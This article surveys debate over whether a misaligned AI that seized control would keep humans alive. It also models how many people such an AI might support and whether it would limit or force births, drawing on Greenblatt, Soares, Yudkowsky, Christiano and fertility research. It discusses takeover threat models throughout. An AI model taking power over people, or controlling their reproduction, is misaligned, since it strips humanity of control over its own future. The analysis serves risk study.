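# Reproductive freedom and population caps for humans kept by a misaligned AI

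## Why a misaligned AI might keep humans alive

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that outdoes people at nearly everything, and some researchers fear that such a system could take control of the world. Most of the debate is about whether anyone would survive. Much less of it is about whether an AI that let some humans live would also let them have children, and if so, how many.

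An AI is misaligned when it has goals that its makers did not intend and would reject. Developers train a modern AI by rewarding behaviour that looks right, not by writing down its goals, so the goals it ends up with may only resemble the ones they intended. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), people who had no way to inspect the AI's reasoning would probably discover the mismatch only after putting it to use.

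In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 Redwood Research essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AIs ending up with effectively all power by means other than deals with humans that the AIs then largely kept. People may well survive a takeover, but they lose control of humanity's future, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats that loss as a strong ground for calling a takeover an ethical catastrophe. A keeper AI is a misaligned AI that holds this kind of power and keeps some humans alive.

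### Why indifference would be enough to kill people

The standard argument for extinction is that a highly capable AI pursuing its own objectives would compete with humans for matter and energy and win, even if it did not hate them. Almost any objective is easier to achieve if the AI stays running and gathers resources, and few possible objectives have a place for humans. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, records this reasoning in 14 chains of argument from 12 speakers.

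In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives several reasons an AI might do so. Plants and animals hold energy that it could burn. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight gives in a day. The Sun holds far more energy, and an AI that surrounded it with solar collectors would leave the Earth to freeze, whether or not it had any use for the people there. Humans who had built one superintelligence might also build a second that could rival the first, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever.

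Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher replying to the same post, thought a ruined climate was more likely and more important than the loss of the Sun. He argued that an AI economy growing as fast as it can will wreck the human habitat as a by-product. Greenblatt describes much the same outcome, including boiling oceans. Soares put the general point more mildly on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025, saying that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

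Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, argued in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that an AI would not leave Earth alone just because it had the rest of space to use. Earth catches about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this to the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, about $77, which Arnault does not give to strangers merely because he can afford to.

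Yudkowsky also doesn't expect trade with the AI to keep humans alive. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything, but a worker may still produce less than the cost of the land and sunlight needed to keep them alive. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but many were sent to glue factories.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that his arithmetic also has a more hopeful side. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth, would keep everyone alive. An AI would still need a motive to provide that energy, but because so little is needed, a very weak motive might be enough.

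### Where a weak motive could come from

Greenblatt uses a different method to estimate what share of its resources an AI would give up by keeping humans alive, and gets a similarly small figure. Building shelters and moving people into them would slow the AI's industrial expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose some resources through this delay because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving out of reach, but he puts the loss at well under a billionth of what it would eventually control. Preserving the Earth itself would take a larger share, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people as uploads, digital copies of their brains that run on computers, might take about a trillionth.

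Christiano estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Human societies spend far more than that on things they barely care about. His examples include treating fictional characters decently and respecting gods that people are fairly sure do not exist.

Training might give a misaligned AI a motive to keep humans alive. Humans feature heavily in the data an AI learns from, and Greenblatt thinks it fairly natural for the AI to retain some small respect for the wishes of existing people, even if its developers get the rest wrong. In this debate, "caring" about humans means only that the AI will give something up for their sake, and it need not feel any warmth toward them.

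An AI might also keep humans alive to trade with someone else who cares about them. As it spreads through space, it may meet aliens who would pay for living humans, and it may keep some humans in case that happens. Greenblatt also takes seriously acausal trade, a bargain between parties who never communicate but can each work out what the other would do in return. In a related idea, a powerful civilisation might simulate AIs that believe they have just won a takeover, and reward those that behave kindly. A real AI that cannot tell whether it is in such a simulation then has a reason to behave kindly too. Many people in the debate find these ideas far-fetched, but Soares, who is sceptical of most of them, grants that an AI might plausibly store people's brain states and sell them to aliens.

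Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, proposes that an advanced AI would guard older species as insurance, in case they have qualities it cannot reproduce. He rates his confidence in this as high, but says that no empirical evidence supports any of his principles. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* bases the protection of humans on the AI's self-interest. It first considers a world where humans can still punish the AI, then one where rival AIs compete for what humans produce. Humans fare worst in that paper under a powerful AI with no long-term stake in humanity. A keeper AI that can make anything it needs without human help would be close to that case, so the argument that it would keep humans alive depends largely on slight concern for them and on outside buyers.

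Both arguments have critics. One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that an AI with a slight preference for something need not devote even a slight share of its resources to it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents fills the whole pantry with peaches rather than setting aside one per cent for apples. A billionth of the reachable universe is still an enormous amount, and an AI might always find a better use for it. Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI accepts small losses for the sake of what it cares about. He pointed out that most people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

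That is a fair account of people, but whether it applies to an AI is much less clear. Another critic objected that humans are only one example to generalise from. A further objection, about trade, was that some buyers might pay for free humans, but others might prefer frozen specimens or a pleasant zoo that also served some purpose of their own.

### How likely survival is

Greenblatt's estimates all assume that a takeover has already happened. He puts the chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive at about 85%, then allows about 20% for the ways a slight motive could fail to save them. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay would be a serious loss to it. Several AIs might be racing one another, with none able to stop for the sake of humans. Or the AI might never act on the motive, much as people and organisations seldom act on their very smallest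 priorities.

That leaves about a 70% chance that the AIs have a slight motive to keep humans alive and that it is enough. The odds of survival improve a little because the AIs might have a much stronger motive, or might be in no hurry to expand. His final estimate is a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone.

He adds 4% to this for AIs that actively want people dead, or want to alter them so much that it amounts to the same thing. He adds another 5% for extinction from the takeover itself, since an AI that is not yet secure may kill people to make sure it wins. This brings the total chance of extinction to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people still die, so around half of everyone now alive dies in expectation.

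He later became somewhat less optimistic. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he put the chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough to spend one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive at 35%. He thought it about 75% likely that trade would give them a reason to do so, provided that they take such trade seriously and nobody outbids those who want humans to survive. He still put the chance of extinction, or something close to it, at about 25%.

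These are only Greenblatt's guesses, and he describes the essay as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. One reader who accepted the outline of his argument still put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%.

In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They discuss survival scenarios to explain why they doubt them, and they do not want these scenarios to distract from their main warning. One would still shout at a friend not to drink poison, even if a brilliant doctor might conceivably save their life but leave them paralysed.

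*Its Favorite Things* argues that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so an AI will not keep them around for their usefulness. An AI might instead keep people alive because it cares about them, but *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that very few of the preferences an AI could end up with amount to the right kind of care. Even if an AI picked up a faint preference for "free people getting what they want," its millions of other preferences would interfere. Human conservationists would probably remove child-killing mosquitoes from nature if they had the power, and an AI that liked having humans around would probably want to change some things about them too.

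The AI might also interpret the phrase in different ways. It might hold humanity to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that events will never start down this path, and they consider even a few happy humans in a terrarium unlikely.

In discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares was less absolute. He wrote that he was not claiming high confidence that humanity would be denied even a small future in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid. He had not thought much about the question because he considers the rest of the universe the great loss.

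Both camps agree that keeping humans alive would take a tiny share of an AI's resources. They disagree about whether training would leave the AI with enough concern for humans to spend that share on them, and nobody has yet built such an AI. If training tends to produce enough concern to spend even a billionth of the AI's resources on humans, extinction is far from certain. If it does not, survival depends on considerations about aliens and simulations, which are a weak basis for expecting it. Greenblatt's percentages cannot settle which is true. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about extinction, their case still implies that an AI that cares about humans in a slightly wrong way would keep them under strange conditions.

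### What the survivors would be free to do

One of the twelve scenarios in the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) is an early description of an AI keeping humans in captivity. In this scenario, listed as "Zookeeper" in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who lament their fate. Tegmark supposes that it would want "at least a minimal breeding population" as a curiosity, much as people keep pandas. Because zoos serve their visitors better than their pandas, he expects the AI to keep the humans fed and safe, with just enough stimulation to make them interesting to watch. In another scenario, "Descendants," AIs treat people very well but phase them out with a global one-child policy.

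Births matter in both scenarios because they can change the number of people the AI has to keep. If humans survive on a small allowance of resources, it may not cover having as many children as they like, even if it covers talking, worship and music, which use about the same amount from one century to the next. Much will depend on exactly what the AI prefers, since it could want humans to exist without wanting more of them. Saving resources need not be the only motive for limiting births. The forum post *Living with AGI* imagines an AI that keeps humans as emergency caretakers, and argues that a minimal population would suit it because small numbers are easier to control.

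Estimates of how many people a takeover would kill do not measure limits on reproduction. Greenblatt counts a takeover as extinction if it leaves every human dead within 300 years, so a total ban on births might qualify, but a strict limit on births would add no deaths to his figures. One commenter on Soares's post went further and explicitly did not count it as killing if the AI let everyone live out a normal lifespan and then let human civilisation end.

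The question of how many children a misaligned AI would let humans have arises only if some humans survive, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, none will.

Reproductive freedom is the ability to decide whether, when, with whom and how often to have children. A population cap is an enforced upper limit on the number of living humans. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates, and replacement fertility is the rate that keeps a population constant. Where few people die young, replacement fertility is about 2.1. It is slightly more than two children for every two parents because slightly more boys are born than girls and some girls die before they can have children. A cap can therefore allow people to have children, but once the population reaches it, and if people live about as long as they do now, women cannot keep averaging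 more than about two children each, even if they want more.

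## How many humans a weak preference would support

An AI could be willing to devote a billionth of its resources to humans and still keep only a few thousand of them. The strength of its preference limits how much it will devote, but the number of people it keeps also depends on whether it values having one more person when it already has many.

A preference is satiable if some finite amount fully satisfies it. Someone who wants a copy of a novel, for example, has little use for a second. An existence preference, meaning a preference that humans exist, doesn't specify how many there should be or how they should live. A few thousand people might satisfy it as well as eight billion would.

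### Three shapes of preference

Suppose the AI keeps N people, and supporting each one takes a share c of its resources. Let B(N) be the benefit it gets from having them, measured as the share of its resources it would give up, at most, to have them. The AI does best by choosing the N that maximizes B(N) − cN.

To estimate c, suppose the AI controls the Sun's whole output, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and allows each person 10,000 watts. That is a hundred times what a human body uses, which leaves plenty for farming, housing and machinery. Each person then uses 2.5 × 10⁻²³ of the AI's energy.

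In the simplest case, the benefit jumps from zero to some amount b when the population reaches a minimum M, and stays flat above it. The AI keeps exactly M people if b is greater than cM, and otherwise keeps none. If M is ten thousand, supporting them would take 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the AI's resources, so an AI willing to use a trillionth could support four million times as many. It would still have no reason to keep more than ten thousand, even if its preference were a thousand times stronger. The outcome depends almost entirely on M, which might be the smallest population that can sustain itself or the eight billion people alive at the takeover.

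If the benefit is a·ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, every doubling of the population is worth the same to the AI. Going from 1,000 people to 2,000 adds as much as going from four billion to eight billion. One more person adds about a/N, so the AI goes on adding people until a/N falls to c, which happens when N = a/c. With a equal to a trillionth, that comes to 40 billion people, about five times as many as are alive today. The AI spends the share a on humans whatever each one costs, so the cheaper they are, the more it keeps. (The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so in theory this AI would pay anything to save the last human. Using ln(1 + N) avoids that and changes the answer by only one person.)

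If the benefit is linear, each person is worth the same amount v, however many there are. The AI keeps nobody if v is less than c. If v is greater than c, it uses all its resources to keep humans, and the Sun's output would support 4 × 10²² of them. Raising v from 2 × 10⁻²³ to 3 × 10⁻²³ is enough to move the AI from keeping nobody to keeping as many people as it can. The critic who compared humans to cheap apples left out of a pantry full of peaches assumed this kind of preference.

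An AI with a linear preference would also look for whatever counted as a person and took the fewest resources. A reader of Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay expected that an AI with some leftover concern for humans would nearly always satisfy that concern with crude simulated humans that constantly praise its work.

The table shows how many people the AI keeps at three strengths of preference. Strength means b in the flat cases, a in the logarithmic case, and, in the linear case, the total value the AI puts on eight billion people.

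| Benefit | A quadrillionth of resources | A trillionth | A billionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps at 10,000 people, then flat | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Jumps at 8 billion people, then flat | none | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Logarithmic | 40 million | 40 billion | 40 trillion |
| Linear | none | 4 × 10²² | 4 × 10²² |

Present-day language models provide a little evidence for the logarithmic shape. *Utility Engineering* (2025) measured how models trade off quantities of various goods, including human lives, and fitted a logarithmic curve to the value each model put on N units of each good. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. An AI that treated the people of each country as a separate good could end up keeping very unequal numbers of them. But the researchers chose the logarithmic curve themselves,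 and a model that prefers more lives to fewer in a questionnaire may not favor more births.

### What the AI would be counting

An AI might care only about the people now alive. The same reader of the Redwood Research essay gave an example in which the AI loses one unit of value for each living human it kills. It values a star at 10 units if humans control it and 1,000 if the AI does. Killing all eight billion people would then lose the AI more value than the solar system is worth to it, but much less than the reachable universe is worth. The AI therefore slows its expansion to spare them, and gives them only what they need to stay alive and perhaps be happy.

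A birth adds nothing to the AI's score in this example, but killing the child afterwards would lower its score, so the AI would have one more person to support. Its concern for living people therefore gives it a reason to prevent births. Without births, the population would die out in little more than a century, unless the AI stopped people from ageing, in which case it could keep the same people indefinitely.

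Concern for the species has nearly the opposite effect. As long as people die, the species needs births, and an AI that cared about nothing else might force people to have children as readily as forbid it. It would choose how many children were born, and perhaps who their parents were, to keep the population going. People often treat animals this way. A commenter in a debate between Soares and Christiano pointed out that humans do a lot to protect endangered species and almost nothing to give individual animals what they want.

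The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares a weakly aligned AI to humans who discover a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. The humans probably wouldn't let the civilisation die out, or let anyone mistreat it, if preventing this were safe and took almost no resources. Most people could agree with that without a view on how many octopuses there should be.

An AI that valued humans as a source of information might not need living ones. It could keep genomes, recordings and brain scans, and storing a person's records would probably take far fewer resources than feeding the person. Each new person would add some information, but probably less than the one before. Births would matter only if the AI wanted to watch people grow up or found a buyer who insisted on living humans.

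### Whether the AI would care what humans want

Many people want children, so an AI that cared about human wishes would have a reason to allow births even if it gave no weight to the unborn. Soares and Christiano argued about this kind of concern in 2023. Christiano reasoned from humans, who care a little about what weaker creatures want. He thought people would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on satisfying the wishes of whatever weak creatures happened to exist, and he saw no good reason to be confident that AIs would care a million times less.

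Soares replied that most of the many ways to "satisfy the preferences" of humans would turn out badly. For example, an AI might simply grant wishes, and only the most careful people would use theirs in a way that left them alive and well. Soares also asked whether an AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up.

He also doubted that humans have the kind of concern Christiano described. He might pay $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could set them on a path to learning the meaning of friendship. He could picture an AI that cared in just the right way to give people a "small, limited, ultimately-childless" but glorious future, though he expected this hope to fail once people learned more about how such an AI works inside.

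Soares did not explain why that future would be childless. He was discussing concern for agents that already exist, and an AI with that concern has no reason of its own to create more. Whether it would let people have children depends on how much weight it gives to their wish to have them.

Christiano answered that someone who finds their help is unwelcome will usually try something else. He wrote that, in practice, respecting what others want often involves ideas like "autonomy and self-determination". He was arguing that an AI's help would not be as bad as death for those it helped, and he did not discuss births. Still, his point counts against a ban on children that nearly everyone hated. It counts less against a limit, because an AI could give people a fixed allowance of resources and let them decide how to use it.

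Soares was less worried about help that people would hate. People's preferences are not very consistent, so they might endorse every step of a change whose result they would have rejected at the start. Births could end this way without a ban. If the AI offered people very long lives and absorbing company, each of them might keep putting off having children for reasons that seemed good at the time. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that an AI would keep existing humans and warp them in a direction it preferred. He thought the argument might raise the chance of this to at least one in a thousand.

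If Christiano is right about this kind of concern, it would give people some say over births, unlike concern for the species or for information.

### What people pay for existence

Humans have existence preferences too, and economists have tried to measure them. In 1967 John Krutilla, of the research organisation Resources for the Future, published "Conservation Reconsidered". According to the organisation's *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50* (2017), one of the reasons the paper gave for valuing the natural environment was simply enjoying the existence of a unique landscape. Economists call this existence value. Someone who will never visit the Grand Canyon may still pay to keep it as it is.

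Existence value has no market price, so economists estimate it by surveying people about what they would pay, a method called contingent valuation. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) tested whether people offer to pay more when they get more. Exxon paid for the research after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it expected the authorities to use such surveys to claim damages.

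The researchers collected 1,205 questionnaires at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. They asked what people would pay for covers on waste-oil ponds, where migrating waterfowl land and die. They told one group that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another group 20,000 and a third 200,000. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. The result surprised Desvousges, who had expected the survey to pass this simple test.

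An AI whose concern for humans was this insensitive to scale would have almost no reason to keep more than the smallest number that counted. But the bird study has serious weaknesses. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, objected that people filling in a form at a mall don't pay close attention, and that a few very large answers distorted the averages. The questionnaires also described the three numbers of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, which makes them sound much more alike than the numbers themselves do. When Carson reanalysed the data with the extreme answers trimmed, people paid more to save a larger share of the birds, though the amounts did not rise steadily from group to group. He also listed more than 30 studies in which people paid significantly more for a larger amount of what was being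 valued.

Exxon and Carson, who used contingent valuation in his own work, had stakes in opposite answers. Even so, Carson's figures don't suggest that people value birds in proportion to their number. Other researchers had given the bird questionnaire to people who thought aloud as they answered. After Carson dropped the two largest answers, the means were $54, $62 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in birds raised the mean by about 64%. In another study, people offered an average of $29 to protect one wilderness area and $79 to protect all 57, which together had about ten times the acreage.

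Surveys that ask one person about several amounts often find that each further increase is worth less. The value of an increase often falls to zero, and can even become negative. People valued two successive rises in the water level of Mono Lake in California, but valued a third much less because it would have toppled many of the lake's famous mineral towers.

These results fit a satiable or a logarithmic preference better than a linear one, but they still allow a wide range of populations. If each person takes very few resources to support, even a slight benefit from each additional person can justify supporting a great many. In the think-aloud study, the extra 198,000 birds were worth $34 to the average person, or about a sixtieth of a cent each. Someone who valued birds at that rate would keep saving them as long as each one cost less than that. For an AI that controlled a star, supporting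 each human could cost far less.

The bird study also did not test how many birds people would consider enough. Desvousges, Gable and colleagues (1993), in *Contingent valuation*, pointed out that even the largest number in the study was under 2% of the population, and that people struggle to value such small changes. Extinction would be a much larger change. A test closer to a keeper AI's situation would ask people how much they would pay for 2,000 surviving birds if all the others were gone, and then how much for 200,000.

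Other critics cited by Carson observed that saving a bird from oil is different from adding one to the population. Someone might pay to keep ducks from dying in an oil pond but pay nothing to breed more. An AI could likewise care a good deal about human deaths and not at all about births.

### Costs that hardly depend on headcount

The main objection to expecting a small population is that the AI may have to give up almost as much to keep a few people as to keep many. In Greenblatt's account, most of the loss comes from the delay to the AI's expansion, and Christiano also thought that leaving the Earth habitable would mean a delay of roughly a month. The AI has to accept much of that delay whether it spares ten thousand people or eight billion.

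Suppose the delay uses up a ten-billionth of the AI's resources, which is consistent with Greenblatt's estimate of well under a billionth. If the AI had only one star, supporting eight billion people at 10,000 watts each would take another 2 × 10⁻¹³ of its resources, or a five-hundredth as much. Cutting the population to ten thousand would therefore reduce the total by only about 0.2%. The actual saving would be even smaller, because Greenblatt's estimate is a share of everything the AI will ever control, which is much more than one star.

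With a fixed loss of this size from the delay, an AI with a logarithmic preference keeps either nobody or at least about 160 billion people. At its best population, the benefit minus the upkeep is a·ln(a/c) − a. If a is a trillionth, this is about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is less than the loss from the delay, so the AI keeps nobody. If a is ten times larger, the benefit minus the upkeep exceeds that loss, and the AI keeps 400 billion people.

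An AI with a flat preference would still want only its minimum number of humans, but it would gain very little by enforcing that limit. Preventing one birth would save it 2.5 × 10⁻²³ of its resources, and watching people closely enough to prevent births would itself use resources. If the watching used more than the child would, the AI would do better to allow the birth. A weak preference is therefore not enough, on its own, to make a small population likely.

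Moving eight billion people into shelters would probably take longer than moving ten thousand, so an AI in a hurry might rescue only a few and let the rest die. That alone would not give it a reason to stop the survivors from having children later. An AI that cared too little to accept the delay might still keep people as uploads, which would probably take far fewer resources. Nobody would then be born unless the AI allowed new minds to be made.

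The number of humans would also matter more to an AI whose other goals were satiable. Christiano noted that an AI might not value ten times as many resources ten times as much. Such an AI would lose little by reaching distant galaxies late, but the space and energy that humans use near the Sun could be a noticeable part of what it wants. Also, c covers only one person, but a child may later have children whom the AI would have to support too.

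## Population growth and its compounding cost

An AI that controls the Sun would save almost no energy by preventing one birth. But the child might later have children, who might have children of their own. If each generation is larger than the one before, the descendants of a single couple will eventually use more energy than everyone alive today.

Each birth adds a person who needs food and housing and may want children too, so reproductive freedom can require more resources with every generation. The resources needed for other freedoms don't grow this way. If a million people travel as they please for a thousand years, they will use about as much energy in the last year as in the first.

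Energy use per person can also compound. If everyone used 1% more each year, total use would rise as fast as it would with 1% annual population growth. An AI could prevent this by giving each person a generous fixed allowance to use however they liked, but that would not limit the number of people who get one. An AI might also forbid some things that use very few resources, such as building a rival AI, because they are dangerous to it.

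### How long a budget would last

If a population starts with N0 people and grows at a constant rate r, then after t years it has N(t) = N0·e^(rt) people, where e is about 2.718. At 1% a year, r is 0.01 and the population doubles about every 69 years. Suppose the AI sets aside enough resources to support B people. Setting N(t) equal to B and solving for t gives the time until they run out:

t = ln(B/N0)/r

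At the same allowance of 10 kilowatts per person, a billionth of the Sun's output would support 40 trillion people, 5,000 times a starting population of eight billion. The natural logarithm of 5,000 is about 8.5, so a population growing at 1% a year would reach that limit in about 850 years. If it could use the Sun's entire output, a billion times as much energy, it would reach the limit in about 2,900 years.

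The table shows how many years eight billion people would take to use up three budgets.

| Share of the Sun's output | People it supports | Growing 0.1% a year | Growing 1% a year | Growing 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trillionth | 40 billion | 1,600 | 160 | 54 |
| A billionth | 40 trillion | 8,500 | 850 | 280 |
| All of it | 4 × 10²² | 29,000 | 2,900 | 970 |

The growth rate matters much more than the AI's generosity. If the population grows 1% a year, a budget ten times as large would delay the limit by only 230 years. Greater efficiency also helps little. If people could live on only the 100 watts their bodies use, they would gain another 460 years. Halving the growth rate would double the time it takes to reach the limit, whatever the budget.

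### Why settling space would not help

Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years settlers can have spread at most t light-years in any direction. The sphere within that distance has a volume of (4/3)πt³ cubic light-years, which grows by a fraction 3/t each year. That is 3% a year after the first century, 1% after three centuries and 0.1% after three thousand years. A population growing steadily at 1% a year therefore grows faster than the space it can reach after year 300, even if most of that space is still empty.

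The Sun's neighbourhood has about four stars per thousand cubic light-years. Suppose stars are this common in every direction, each is as bright as the Sun, and settlers capture all of a star's light as soon as they could possibly arrive. All three assumptions are far too generous. Even so, a population of eight billion growing at 1% a year would need all of that light after about 5,100 years, only 2,200 years later than if it had stayed in the Solar System.

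The AI faces the same limit. It might promise humans a billionth of everything it will ever control, which is far more than one star, but it can't hand over galaxies before it reaches them. Slower population growth would delay the shortage, but any constant rate above zero eventually leads to one.

### What Malthus got wrong

Thomas Robert Malthus made the classic version of this argument in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). In simplified form, it holds that a population multiplies while its food and other necessities grow only by steady additions, so the population must reach the limit of its resources, and then poverty stops its growth.

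A historian's blog post, ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), accepts this logic but rejects its premises. Malthus was writing early in Britain's demographic transition, the shift from high to low death and birth rates. Death rates fall first, so for a while the population grows unusually fast. Malthus assumed this growth was normal, but so far every society that has gone through the transition has done so only once. Earlier farming populations grew so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a new technique could arrive before they hit the limit.

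Kuruc (2026), in *Low Fertility and Population Decline*, similarly finds that the availability of natural resources is not an important factor in living standards in a modern economy.

Fears of overpopulation nevertheless lasted well into the twentieth century. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson gave "Malthusian pressures" as the reason a civilisation would have to build a shell of collectors around its star, though ACOUP considers that proposal a joke at his colleagues' expense.

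Some of these objections to Malthus would not apply under a keeper AI. New inventions have repeatedly raised the amount that people can produce, but people living on a fixed allowance could only use it more efficiently. A careful keeper would also protect them from the plagues and invasions that used to cut populations back. The remaining objection is that people in most of the world now choose to have small families, and they might go on doing so under an AI.

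### Whether the population would grow at all

World fertility was a little under five children per woman in 1950. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) puts the current rate at 2.3, one child fewer than around 1990. *Human Extinction* (2025) lists three other recent estimates that are slightly lower, from 2.2 to 2.29, and cautions that fertility is hard to estimate for the world as a whole.

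In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) think global fertility has probably already fallen below the replacement rate. That rate is higher for the world than for rich countries because more people in poor countries die young. The two economists put the global replacement rate at about 2.2 children per woman and expect the population to peak at around 9 billion in about 2056, according to Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

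The newest UN projection, announced in *UN projects world population to peak within this century* (2024), has a later and higher peak, with the population rising from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falling slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. Recent births support the lower forecast. Aris reports that parents in 37 countries with recent data had about 1.65 million fewer babies than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%.

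Few population projections go past 2100. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (IIASA, 2026) reports one that does, by Samir KC of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. In his central scenario, fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman and the population falls to about 4.2 billion by 2300. His other scenarios for that year range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion. The largest projected population is only 1.6 times the smallest in 2100, but 16 times the smallest in 2300.

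Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, economists at the University of Texas at Austin, argued in their 2025 book *After the Spike* that the decline could last. In one of their examples, summarised by The Dangerous Economist (2025), if world fertility fell to the current US rate of 1.6, the population would peak at 10.2 billion in 2080 and then shrink without levelling off. When every two parents have 1.5 children, each generation is three quarters the size of the last, so generations shrink by 44% after two rounds.

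*The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) uses completed cohort fertility as evidence that low fertility lasts. This is the average number of children that women born in a given year have over their lives. Annual birth rates can dip when women put off having children and recover when they have them later, but these changes in timing don't affect cohort fertility. The article, quoted at length in Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), counts 24 countries where cohort fertility has ever dropped below 1.9, and no later cohort in any of them has reached 2.1.

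That record is striking but short. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) points out that demographers have observed fertility after the transition in only a handful of countries and for a limited time. A keeper AI might plan for thousands of years, and in that time a small group with a high birth rate could matter a great deal.

### Whether large families would take over

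Suppose that 0.1% of the population belongs to a group that grows by 3% a year, while everyone else shrinks by 1% a year. The majority starts out 999 times as large, and the ratio falls by about 4% a year, so the group outnumbers the majority after ln(999)/0.04, or about 173 years. If the world starts with eight billion people, its population falls for about 145 years, to 2.5 billion, and then rises. The group alone passes eight billion after 230 years and needs a billionth of the Sun's output after about 510. Despite the initial decline, that is sooner than in the earlier example, where everyone grew by 1% a year.

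Kolk, Cownden and Enquist modelled a version of this process in 2014. Colleran (2016) explains in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* that their model separates the family size people would prefer, which they inherit from their parents, from the way of life they adopt, which they can copy from others. At the start, 80% of people would prefer a small family. Once a few people show that a life with a small family is possible, it spreads quickly and fertility falls. The minority who still want large families then leave more descendants, and if children reliably inherit their parents' preferences, fertility recovers. Fertility stays low only if new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing.

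Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, put numbers on the recovery. Studies of twins and families suggest that genes account for 20 to 40% of the variation in how many children people have in countries that have been through the transition. Collins and Page took 30% and applied an equation that animal breeders use:

change in fertility per generation = 0.3 × (θ − f)

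f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average number of children in the family a child grows up in, which is larger because big families contain more of the children. The paper assumes family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for random counts, which makes θ exactly f + 1. Fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation whatever its level, so a country at 1.5 children per woman would reach 3.0 in five generations, or about 150 years.

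When Collins and Page added this effect to a UN forecasting model, projected world fertility at the end of the century rose from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman, and the projected population in 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. Both population figures now look high, since the UN's more recent projection is 10.2 billion. They acknowledged that new ways of life or technologies, such as virtual reality attractive enough to change how people spend time together, could delay the recovery in fertility.

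Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, objected that this model implies constantly rising fertility in developed countries, where fertility has mostly fallen for half a century. They also pointed out that a group with large families can still shrink if too many of its children leave. Let F be the average number of daughters per woman in the group, and p the share of those daughters who grow up to have large families. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever p × F is less than 1.

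They give an example in which some daughters from large families go on to have small ones, and vice versa. Women with large families have 1.2 daughters on average, and 80% of those daughters also have large families. Other women average 0.33 daughters, 25% of whom have large families. A daughter's choices still depend strongly on her mother's, but the population eventually shrinks by about 1.3% per generation.

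The effect of departures depends on family size. The group in the 173-year example grows by 3% a year, so it must multiply by about 2.5 every 30-year generation, which takes about five children per woman if nobody leaves. With families that large, the group would shrink only if more than about 60% of the children in each generation left, so departures alone are a weak reason to expect it to disappear.

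The stronger reason is that birth rates have been falling within high-fertility groups too. Arenberg and colleagues looked at surveys from 48 countries, most of them poor or middle-income, and found fertility falling in all but two. When they divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town, fertility was falling in every group. In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children over their lifetimes than women born in the 1940s.

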